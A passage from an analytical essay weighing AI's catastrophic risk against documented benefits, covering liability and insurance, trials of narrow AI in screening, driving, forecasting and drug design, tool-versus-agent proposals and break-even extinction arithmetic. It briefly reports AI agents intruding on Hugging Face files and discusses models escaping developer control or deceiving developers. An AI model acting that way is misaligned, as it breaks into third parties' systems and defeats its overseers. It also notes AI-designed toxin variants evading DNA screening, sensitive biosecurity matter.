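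The insurers' reasons are sound from their own point of view. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a factory camera system that misjudges quality and passes an entire faulty production run, which turns one mistake into thousands of identical claims. Insurance depends on losses being mostly independent, so that premiums from clients without losses can pay the claims of those with them. If thousands of companies rely on the same few models, one flaw could cause losses at all of them at once. According to CSIS, generative AI fails three of the nine tests that insurers use for a new risk: the largest possible loss is too big, nobody knows how often losses will happen, and the insurer cannot see what its client is doing.

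When insurance is compulsory, losing it can stop a business from operating. In 2012 the United States and its allies prevented most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian oil by cutting off their liability insurance, which ships needed to enter almost any large oil port. CSIS warns that insurance policies that exclude AI could similarly slow its adoption, since many companies will not do what they cannot insure.

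Insurance exclusions for AI would be a poorly targeted safety measure, because they fall on hospitals, manufacturers and shops that use AI, which are mostly not the companies developing the most dangerous systems. No law requires an AI developer to have insurance before it trains or tests a model. A bank might therefore give up a useful chatbot for lack of cover while a developer went on testing models that can break into other companies' networks. A few insurers offer AI policies with conditions. Munich Re insures an AI tool for screening mortgages after evaluating it, and Beazley asks clients how they govern their AI. These policies are closer to what supporters of insurance hope for, but the specialist ones pay at most $25 million to $50 million per client.

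CSIS proposes that the federal government keep a database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's confidential reporting system, and that state and federal officials work together on the exclusions before they spread further. It also proposes that licensed independent organisations check companies' safeguards and that Congress prepare a version of Price-Anderson for catastrophic losses. The database and independent checks would make it easier to tell careful companies from careless ones. A version of Price-Anderson could make AI easier to insure but also more dangerous, if it capped developers' liability without the strict licensing that came with nuclear power. CSIS is mainly concerned with getting businesses to adopt AI, and its plan would need more safety measures to address worries about extinction.

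### What the leading companies could pay

OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance. By October 2025 it had raised $60 billion, so it could pay for most ordinary harm from its own funds. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, or slightly more than Hurricane Katrina cost. With that much money, both companies are far from judgment-proof, and they probably would not ignore lawsuits over individual deaths.

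Courts and insurers are less able to deal with larger disasters. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, on 26 October. The filing warns investors that its technology could pose existential risks and that a catastrophic incident could do more harm than any insurer could cover, and possibly more than "the insurance industry in the aggregate" could (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic's existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

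Lawyers include remote dangers in a prospectus to protect the company from shareholders who might later complain that nobody warned them, so the statement is not a forecast. Still, it comes from a company with good reason to reassure its investors, and it matches what economists say about harm that exceeds a firm's value. Shareholders who read it may demand more caution, although the founders will keep 50.1 percent of the votes on most questions. Anthropic also concedes in the filing that its success depends on having the best models, and that their abilities may grow faster than its safety measures. If investors punish the company sooner for falling behind than for taking risks, the stock market will add to the pressure to race.

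### What the companies have asked of legislators

Anthropic and OpenAI stated their positions on liability most clearly in 2024, during a dispute over a California bill, SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe and let the attorney general sue those that did not. Anthropic asked legislators to remove most enforcement that could occur before any harm and instead hold developers responsible for catastrophes they caused. Under this proposal, courts would consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. After the bill was amended, Anthropic told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that such rules should be federal. The governor vetoed it.

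In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder successor, SB 53, which became law. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report certain serious incidents, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law does not give victims of a catastrophe a new right to damages. That same year, OpenAI asked the White House to override state AI laws for companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government.

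Anthropic's position in 2024 was close to the one Sacks took two years later, that companies should choose their own precautions and be made to pay if those fail. The warning in Anthropic's own prospectus that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe is now the best argument against relying on that approach. OpenAI's request would also weaken the pressure, because state attorneys general have brought many of the most important cases against OpenAI, and a broad override could take away some of the laws they use.

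### Injuries that repeat and disasters that happen once

ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by September 2025. A fault that seriously harmed one in every million weekly users would harm more than 700 people a week. Families would compare their experiences, lawyers would find patterns in the logs, and a court could see what the company knew and when. The company could then change the product and see within months whether complaints fell. Liability and insurance both depend on this kind of repetition, because an insurer needs many small losses before it can price the risk of another.

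A system that permanently escapes its developer's control may do so only once. The Hugging Face intrusion was a less extreme case. The victim was a third party, but it was competent enough to notice the attack, trace it and identify exactly which files the agents had reached. A less capable victim might never have known whose agents were responsible. The 27 disclosures out of more than 80 suggest that the public depends heavily on developers to report on themselves.

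Some of the care companies take to prevent small harms should also help prevent large ones. Better isolation of tests protects Hugging Face and would also make it harder for a more dangerous model to escape. But training a chatbot not to encourage suicide does little to reveal whether a model would deceive its developers. Executives who have spent two years answering lawsuits may also listen more to their safety staff, though nobody has measured whether they do.

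Legal pressure therefore makes it slightly less likely that developers will deploy dangerous systems or fail to contain them. In the four-premise example, it might justify lowering that probability from 60 percent to perhaps 55, which would reduce the total risk from about 13 percent to 12. Halving the probability would take something closer to the oversight that nuclear power and aviation eventually had, with inspectors who can stop a test before it goes wrong and a safe way for people to report near misses.

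## Trials and field measurements of what narrow AI has delivered

People who think AI's benefits outweigh its danger often point to cancer screening, driverless cars, storm forecasts and new medicines. Narrow AI already works in all four fields, but most researchers who tested it measured accuracy, speed or cost rather than lives saved. A more accurate scan, for example, saves a life only if earlier treatment works better. To weigh these benefits against a catastrophe, we need to know how many of the gains save lives.

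### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) has the strongest design of any study in these four fields. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at Lund University randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI software gave each mammogram a risk score, sent the riskier ones to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas.

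| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results in the first four rows. Radiologists using AI found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings, and false alarms hardly changed.

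The last row counts interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due, and which tend to be aggressive. These results took longer because the researchers had to follow the women for two years. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, which gives the full results, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report that the rate was 12 percent lower with AI, with a 95 percent range from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20 percent worse on this measure. It succeeded but did not show that AI was better, so the results support a weaker claim than the "fewer missed cancer cases" announced in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

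The totals raise another doubt. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other, counting both those caught by screening and those that turned up later. Screening with AI caught 76 more, while only 11 fewer turned up later. The standard group probably has undetected cancers that match some of the remaining 65, and the next round of screening will find them. Others may be tumours that would never have caused trouble and were treated needlessly. Chance could also account for part of the gap. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks the benefit is genuine because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but 23 of the 76 were in situ, meaning they had not invaded the surrounding tissue, and those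 are more likely to be harmless.

Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. Every extra tumour found at screening raises sensitivity, whether or not it was dangerous, so the increase does not by itself show that screening caught more dangerous cancers. MASAI's firmest result is therefore the saving in radiologists' time, which could help a great deal where radiologists are scarce. The trial did not measure deaths.

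At least one trial of narrow AI has measured its effect on deaths. In Taiwan, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested software that reads electrocardiograms and warns doctors about hospital patients at high risk of dying. Among 15,965 patients, 3.6 percent of those whose doctors received the warnings died within 90 days, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. This is direct evidence that the warnings saved lives, about seven per thousand patients. However, the evidence comes from one hospital system, and the range of uncertainty only just excludes no effect.

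### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in five American metropolitan areas. It reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 crashes instead of about 58). Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, and their most recent paper there covers the first 56.7 million miles.

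The baseline of 58 is an estimate, since nobody knows exactly how many crashes people would have had on those trips. Waymo calculates it from police reports and mileage records for the counties where it operates. It excludes motorways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. The resulting baseline for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the figure for Phoenix. Waymo also raises the baseline for injury crashes to account for the 32 percent that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries.

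The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers used federal crash records for 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 of these crashes, 68 percent fewer than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. In San Francisco, Waymo had only 35 percent fewer reportable crashes. In Austin, its rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small.

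The results do not cover other companies' cars. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), Waymo's competitors do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate how often their cars crash.

Critics also dispute whether the average driver is the right comparison, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. It has stronger evidence that the newness of its cars doesn't explain most of the difference. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25 million miles Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers generally, and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models.

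Streetsblog USA (2026) argues that public transport is far safer than any car and that Waymo's taxis add to traffic, since they spend nearly 15 percent more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. The extra traffic is a drawback, but it is unlikely to cancel the safety benefit. At Waymo's injury rate, injuries would increase only if Waymo's taxis drove more than five miles for every mile of human driving they replaced.

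### Why a randomised trial is stronger evidence

MASAI assigned women to AI-supported screening at random, so the two groups could differ only by chance, even in ways nobody thought to measure. The researchers also registered in advance what they would count. Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive. It can adjust for the neighbourhood but not yet for the time of day, although people crash more at night. Waymo also chose the baseline, and it profits from a good result.

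*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, found that radiologists detected about 18 percent more cancers when they used AI. The radiologists decided for themselves when to use it, so the mammograms they read with AI may have differed from those they read without it. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections work only for differences that were recorded.

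A very large effect can make up for a weaker study design. Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would disappear only if people driving the same trips had less than a fifth as many of these crashes as the company estimates. The IIHS, using a different method, found nearly the same reduction. It seems safe to conclude that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, even if the exact percentage is uncertain.

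The effect on deaths is harder to establish. American drivers have between 1.1 and 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, they would have had three or four over the distance Waymo has driven, and Waymo says it has too few miles for a finding on deaths. Its announced figure of "at least 841 people" who avoided injuries is also a calculation. It assumes one injured person for each crash that the baseline predicts but that did not happen.

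### Hurricane forecasts

Forecasters used to need one kind of model for a storm's path, which depends on winds across the globe, and another for its strength, which depends on small-scale processes near its centre. In August 2026 Google DeepMind published a single model in *Nature* that predicts both. According to the laboratory's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that would normally take about a decade.

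The 2026 season is a better test, because nobody could have tuned the model to storms that had not yet formed. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that up to 6 September the model had predicted storm tracks in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific better than any other public model. It also beat the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, whose forecasters can consult the model. The figures came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center and a co-author of the *Nature* paper, so the check is not fully independent.

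Another AI model, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts ran in 2025, was less impressive. It predicted hurricane tracks better than the centre's conventional model, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) found that it had basically no skill at predicting intensity.

All this evidence is about forecast accuracy. The head of Jamaica's weather service has told Google DeepMind that early evacuation before Hurricane Melissa in 2025 saved lives, which is very likely true, but nobody has estimated how many more people would have died with the older forecasts. A better forecast also helps only where people hear the warning, believe it and have somewhere to go.

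### AlphaFold and AI-designed drugs

A protein is a chain that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind system, predicts the shape from the protein's chemical sequence in minutes. Its public database contains over 200 million predicted structures, and by late 2025 more than three million researchers had used it. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

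The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies science policy, found that scientists who used AlphaFold submitted over 40 percent more new experimental structures to the public archive. The most productive laboratories may have adopted AlphaFold first, so it may not have caused the whole increase. Its predictions also need checking, because Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared them with experimental data and found serious errors in about a tenth of the highest-confidence predictions.

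Finding a structure is an early step towards a drug, and most drug candidates fail much later. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) tallied the clinical trial results of drugs discovered with AI. In phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase 2, which first tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about the usual rate. With so few drugs, these success rates could easily change, but they suggest that AI has become good at designing usable molecules but not yet at predicting which ones will work in patients.

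The most advanced drugs developed with AI also suggest real but early progress. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by about 20 with a placebo. Takeda's zasocitinib succeeded in two phase 3 trials, the last stage before approval, in December 2025. But it treats psoriasis, which is seldom fatal, and its designers relied heavily on physical simulation, so not everyone counts it as an AI drug. At the end of 2025, regulators had not approved any drug that AI had designed from scratch.

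AI's clearest contribution to saving lives with a drug was finding a new use for an old one. In February 2020, scientists at the company BenevolentAI used its software to search for existing medicines that might help against Covid-19 and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis pill. In Britain's RECOVERY trial, which randomised more than 8,000 hospital patients, 12 percent of those who received baricitinib died, compared with 14 percent of those who did not. Doctors might have thought of the drug anyway, but the software helped identify it within weeks.

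### What narrow systems have done wrong

Narrow AI also causes harm, some of it well documented. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined software that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. Its designers had trained it to predict medical costs as a substitute for illness. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software gave Black patients lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients chosen for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

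Doctors can also trust a system too much. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists mammograms with suggested readings, some deliberately wrong, that the radiologists believed came from AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82 percent to 46 percent when the suggestion was wrong. A programme that replaces two readers with one reader and a machine therefore loses some protection if the reader defers to the machine, although MASAI found no overall loss of accuracy.

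Using AI may also weaken doctors' skills. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit from randomised trials in colonoscopy and breast screening, but researchers have also measured a possible loss of skill in colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI. The doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 28.4 percent of patients before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised, and the patients or the workload may also have changed. If the loss is real, a hospital that adopts AI has to keep it running or retrain its staff.

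Crash statistics also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses.

The gravest potential harm from narrow AI is biological. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), a team led by Microsoft, used AI protein-design tools to create tens of thousands of variants of 72 toxins and other dangerous proteins, and much of the screening software missed many of them. Updated versions of the software still missed about 3 percent of the variants most likely to work. The team never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. The result still counts against treating narrow AI as the safe alternative, because the same kind of tool helps design medicines.

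### Lives saved each year

None of these studies supports a firm worldwide total, but a rough one is possible.

A British expert panel estimated in 2012 that mammography screening prevents one death for every 180 women who attend for twenty years, or about one death per 1,260 mammograms if women are screened every three years. AI raised sensitivity by about 9 percent in the MASAI trial. If deaths prevented rise in proportion, AI prevents one more death for about every 14,000 mammograms. That assumption is generous, given the doubts about the extra cancers detected with AI.

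Waymo's fleet now drives about 200 million miles a year. Human drivers would have two or three fatal crashes over that distance, and Waymo presumably avoids most of them. Tropical cyclones killed about 700,000 people over the past fifty years, or 14,000 a year, though two storms, in Bangladesh and Myanmar, caused well over a third of those deaths. We can only guess what share of cyclone deaths better forecasts could prevent.

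| Use | Assumption | Lives saved a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography | AI helps to read 10 million mammograms | About 700 |
| Waymo | 200 million miles, most fatal crashes avoided | 2 or 3 |
| Cyclone forecasts | 1 to 5 percent fewer deaths | 140 to 700 |
| AI-designed drugs | None yet in wide use | About 0 |

The total is around 1,000 lives saved a year. It could be a few hundred if the extra cancers were mostly harmless, or a few thousand if warning systems like the Taiwanese one are working in many hospitals. It also depends on what counts as AI. American regulators expect automatic emergency braking, which relies on machine vision in many cars, to save at least 360 lives a year once every car has it. The total leaves out injuries avoided and working time saved, for which the evidence is better.

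Saving 10,000 lives a year would take much wider use or a new kind of success. Reading 100 million mammograms a year with AI, more than twice as many as American clinics perform, would save about 7,000 lives on the same generous assumption. To save 1,000 people a year, driverless cars as safe as Waymo's would have to cover roughly 100 billion miles, which is 500 times Waymo's present annual distance but only about 3 percent of American driving. A drug that prevented 1 percent of breast cancer deaths would save 7,000 lives a year, since the disease kills about 700,000 women annually, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Such a drug would first have to pass the later trials, where AI has shown no clear advantage so far.

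Hospital warning software may be the quickest way for narrow AI to save lives, because it exists and a trial in Taiwan found fewer deaths with it. If that result held elsewhere, using the system for 1.4 million similar patients a year would save about 10,000 lives, or about 600 at the low end of the trial's uncertainty range.

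## Can the benefits be had without general AI?

The software in the Taiwanese and Swedish trials was useful even though it could not write a letter or plan a journey. People who cite such results against slowing AI down may mean that narrow AI provides the benefits. If so, the results are no reason to build the general systems that the case for existential risk is about, because a government could forbid superintelligence and still allow mammogram software. Or they may mean that the biggest benefits, such as cures for most cancers, will need general AI. Those benefits do count in favour of building it, but anyone who cites them has to weigh them against its risks, and a trial of mammogram software is poor evidence of how large the benefits are.

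General AI would often bring a benefit sooner rather than make it possible. Suppose narrow AI would eventually find a drug that prevents 1 percent of breast cancer deaths, and general AI would find it ten years sooner. The drug would save about 7,000 lives a year, so general AI would save about 70,000 more. The drug's whole value counts as a benefit of general AI only if narrow AI would never have found the drug. Much therefore depends on what people can achieve with limited systems, and on whether they would keep those systems limited.

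### Tools, services and a scientist without goals

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person does and displays them, but leaves the driving to someone else. *Tools versus agents* defines both as systems that calculate which action would do most to raise some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool only describes it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. A tool asked how to prevent human suffering might list both killing everyone and curing every disease, and a person reading the list would choose the cure.

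This protects people only if they can tell which plan is the bad one. That is easy with two plans of a few words each, but it would be much harder with a thousand-page plan for a new vaccine factory, especially if the reader had turned to the system because the problem was too difficult for people.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with goals. In Drexler's alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, many systems each do a bounded job, such as translating a text, designing a circuit or training another system. Together they could do whatever a superintelligence could, including AI research, without any one of them pursuing a goal beyond its task. Language models fit this description less well, since one model now does thousands of jobs. In a 2023 update, Drexler kept the framework and applied it to language models. A general model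 can still work as a service if each user gives it one bounded task, though the same model can also run for days on a vague instruction.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in Keep the Future Human (2025) that nobody should build systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy until their makers can guarantee that the systems are secure. He sees the danger in the combination, so a system with only one or two of these properties would be acceptable. For example, AlphaFold is extremely good at one job and takes no actions, and a driverless car acts by itself but only on the road.

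*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar list. It claims that an AI needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act on the world before it can escape human control in the ways the paper fears, so removing any one of these would prevent most such accidents. The paper's proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but restrict the goals and the ability to act. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit well, and another would answer questions by averaging over the theories. If two theories had equal weight and only one implied that a drug was poisonous, the system would put the chance of poisoning at about a half, where an ordinary model might settle on one theory and state it confidently. To stop the system's predictions from influencing events, researchers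 could ask it what would happen in a world where it did not exist.

Scientist AI would be general, since people could ask it about anything, and so would Karnofsky's tool. Both proposals seek the benefits of AI without autonomy, while Drexler's and Aguirre's also allow for limits on breadth. Removing autonomy matters for the argument from benefits because a system that suggested cures without acting on its own might provide much of the value of general AI. But nobody has built a Scientist AI that rivals the leading models. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, researchers had tried its central methods only in particular fields, on theories short enough for a much smaller network to generate.

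### Why tools turn into agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, is the best-known reply to Karnofsky. Its argument is partly economic. A person who has to approve each step slows everything down, so a trading program that waits for permission will lose to one that doesn't. Gwern also thinks agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose what to read, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem should learn more from the same computing power than one that only uses what people give it. If so, limiting a system's autonomy makes it less capable as well as less convenient.

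Ben West's *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) compared the two predictions. At the time, chatbots were far more general than Google Maps but did little except answer questions, so each side could claim some support. Events since have mostly favoured Gwern. Companies now sell agents, and their own researchers give them hours of work at a time. The claim about learning has also held up fairly well, because the trial-and-error training that made models better at long tasks also made them better at mathematics.

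Bengio and colleagues admit that someone could turn even their system into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next action an agent with some goal would take, carries out that action and reports the result back. They propose having another copy of the system estimate the chance that a question or answer would lead to harm, and withholding the answer if the chance is too high. This could work while the system runs on its developer's own computers. It would fail if someone stole the model and ran it without the check, which is one reason they also want laws and treaties.

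Gwern's argument is weaker in fields where people want a human decision for its own sake. The software in the Swedish trial saved radiologists time, but they still decided whom to recall. A fully automatic system would save more time, but if it cleared a woman who had cancer, the hospital would have to explain why a machine had made that decision.

### OpenAI's protein designs

Many medicines work by sticking to a particular protein in the body. Since 2023 researchers have used specialised models such as RFdiffusion to design new proteins for this purpose. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design them too.

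In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 used reasoning and ordinary code to draw three-dimensional shapes for small proteins that might bind to one of five human proteins. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, then chose amino acids that should fold into each shape, and two more, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, picked which candidates to make. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of them in the laboratory. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 35 of these, or 10.9 percent, bound to their targets. Every target had at least one success, but 18 of the 35 bound to IL-17A.

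The original RFdiffusion paper reported a success rate of 19 percent, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) points out. The comparison is rough, since the two teams may have counted successes differently. It is fairer than it looks in one respect, because RFdiffusion also produces only shapes, and its makers used other models to choose the sequences and discard weak candidates. GPT-6.2 replaced one specialised part of a longer process. Three of the five targets were the same in both studies, and GPT-6.2 had only 9 of its successes on those three. If OpenAI tested about the same number of designs for each target, its success rate on those three was under 5 percent.

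A later experiment used the general model, instead of SolubleMPNN, to write new amino-acid sequences for a known structure. For one target, 85 percent of the sequences bound, and for another, 62 percent did. The model also redesigned parts of antibodies, and about two-thirds of the redesigned antibodies still bound. These tasks are easier because they start from a shape that already works.

| Task | OpenAI's model | Specialised model |
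|---|---|---|
| Small proteins that bind in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2) | 19% (RFdiffusion) |
| Building a protein around a required feature, judged by computer | 43.7% (unreleased model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Predicting how a drug molecule sits in a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, out of 1 | 0.38 (best unreleased model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

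On the second task, GPT-6.2 itself did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. On the third, DiffDock-L is a weak baseline, since AlphaFold 3 scored about 76 percent on the same benchmark in 2024. OpenAI also warns that its models may have memorised some answers, because the test structures were public. A protein that binds still needs much more development to become a medicine, and OpenAI published nothing on how strongly the new proteins bind or whether they are toxic.

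*Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) describes a different method that Anthropic had tried in August. Claude worked as an agent that chose, installed and ran the specialised models itself. Two outside laboratories found that 354 of its 1,320 designs (27 percent) bound, with successes on 14 of 15 targets. This rate was higher than OpenAI's, but the targets were mostly different, so it does not prove that the method is better. The result does suggest that a general model can be most useful here by operating narrow tools, which people can also do, though more slowly.

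Giving up general AI today would therefore slow protein design somewhat, but probably do little harm to its quality. That may change, because OpenAI produced the shapes without a specialised biology model, and its unreleased model already beats RFdiffusion on a computer test. If laboratory tests show the same advantage, biologists will have a new reason to want general models. They will also have to worry about misuse, because general models now have the dangerous abilities of narrow tools. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an earlier OpenAI model could reproduce published biological AI tools.

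### Where specialised systems still lead

General models are very far behind narrow AI in structure prediction, and they seem to be behind in several other fields where narrow AI has helped most. The best hurricane forecasts of 2026 came from a model trained on atmospheric records. Waymo's software has to react to a pedestrian in a fraction of a second, which a large model reasoning at length cannot do. Hospital software has to read thousands of electrocardiograms cheaply. All these tasks rely on measurements or images, and the public internet contains few good examples of them. General models also still make many of their mistakes in visual perception, but they are improving at it quickly, so narrow AI's lead in reading medical images may be the least secure.

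Narrow and general AI also overlap. Waymo said in December 2025 that one component of its driving software builds on Gemini, Google's general model. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes a protein model made from a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, and *AMix-2* (2026) combines protein sequences and ordinary language in a single model. In each case, narrow AI has gained something from general AI. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a ban on more powerful general models would not stop anyone from building on old ones.

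### Where the money goes

Investors strongly prefer general AI. Waymo, one of the richest companies in narrow AI, raised $16 billion in February 2026, slightly less than Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter. Isomorphic Labs, which Google DeepMind set up to design drugs, raised $600 million in 2025. Bengio's non-profit LawZero, which is trying to build Scientist AI, started that year with about $30 million.

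Clinics are the only customers for a system that reads mammograms, while almost any business might pay for a general model. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, which would justify far more investment than anyone has made so far. With rewards that large, competing companies will not choose narrow systems just because they are safer.

Revenue is a bad guide to public benefit, though. AlphaFold's database is free, so revenue doesn't include its value to researchers. Investors prefer general AI because they expect it to be profitable, and their preference would be much the same if narrow AI saved more lives per dollar.

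### Could a policy favour narrow systems?

Aguirre would cap training runs at 10^27 operations, about twice what Grok 4 used, and impose strict liability on systems that combine intelligence, generality and autonomy. The cap would hardly affect narrow AI. EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3, one of the largest protein models, with about 10^24 operations, a thousandth of the limit. Inspectors can also measure computing power much more easily than they can tell whether a system has goals.

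Regulators can also distinguish narrow AI from general AI by purpose. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act exclude models that only transcribe speech, play games or simulate the weather from the rules for general-purpose AI, even if training them took 10^24 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was stricter about narrow models in biology. It required developers to report general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but the lower threshold made sense, since some narrow tools are dangerous enough to need their own rules.

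A cap would separate general from narrow AI less well than these numbers suggest. Models below the cap are already general, and anyone can run them as agents, so the cap would limit how capable such agents become but would not eliminate them. It would also weaken as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 10^27 operations would achieve as much two years from now as 9 × 10^27 do today, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap.

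Governments could also fund what narrow AI lacks, which is often data and testing rather than chips. AlphaFold was trained on a public archive that experimental biologists had been filling since 1971, and AI-designed drugs now tend to fail in the trials that test whether they work. Money for new archives and trials would do little for a company building superintelligence. Money for chips or for training AI researchers would be harder to confine to narrow AI, because the same chips run narrow and general systems and researchers can change employers. Methods also spread from narrow AI to general AI. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's general models, in 2017 to improve machine translation.

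## Calculations that weigh the benefits against extinction

If AI saves one million lives a year for twenty years, it saves 20 million people. If it kills everyone, it kills about eight billion. The break-even probability of extinction is B / (B + L), where B is the 20 million saved and L is the eight billion killed. This is about 0.25 percent, or one chance in 400. Above that, expected deaths exceed expected lives saved, even if only people alive now count.

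A million lives a year is generous compared with the thousand or so that narrow AI seems to save at present. Other assumptions move the answer a great deal:

| Benefit if all goes well | Who counts | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lives a year for 20 years | People alive now | 0.00025% |
| 1 million lives a year for 20 years | People alive now | 0.25% |
| 10 million lives a year for 20 years | People alive now | 2.4% |
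| One extra year of life for everyone | People alive now | 2.4% |
| Twenty extra years of life for everyone | People alive now | 33% |
| 1 million lives a year for 20 years | 10^16 future people as well | 0.0000002% |

The rows about longer life assume that people have 40 years left on average. Two rows give the same 2.4 percent because saving 200 million people for 40 years each adds eight billion years of life, or one year per person. If the people saved were mostly old and had only ten years left, each would count for a quarter as much, and the 0.25 percent would fall to about 0.06 percent. The figure of 10^16 is Bostrom's conservative estimate of how many people could still live on Earth.

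The calculation must count only the risk and benefit that the system in question adds. If narrow AI could save 900,000 of the million lives by itself, the break-even probability for building general AI would be 0.025 percent. A developer who argues that its own system adds very little risk, because rivals will build superintelligence anyway, must also accept that those rivals would deliver most of the benefits.

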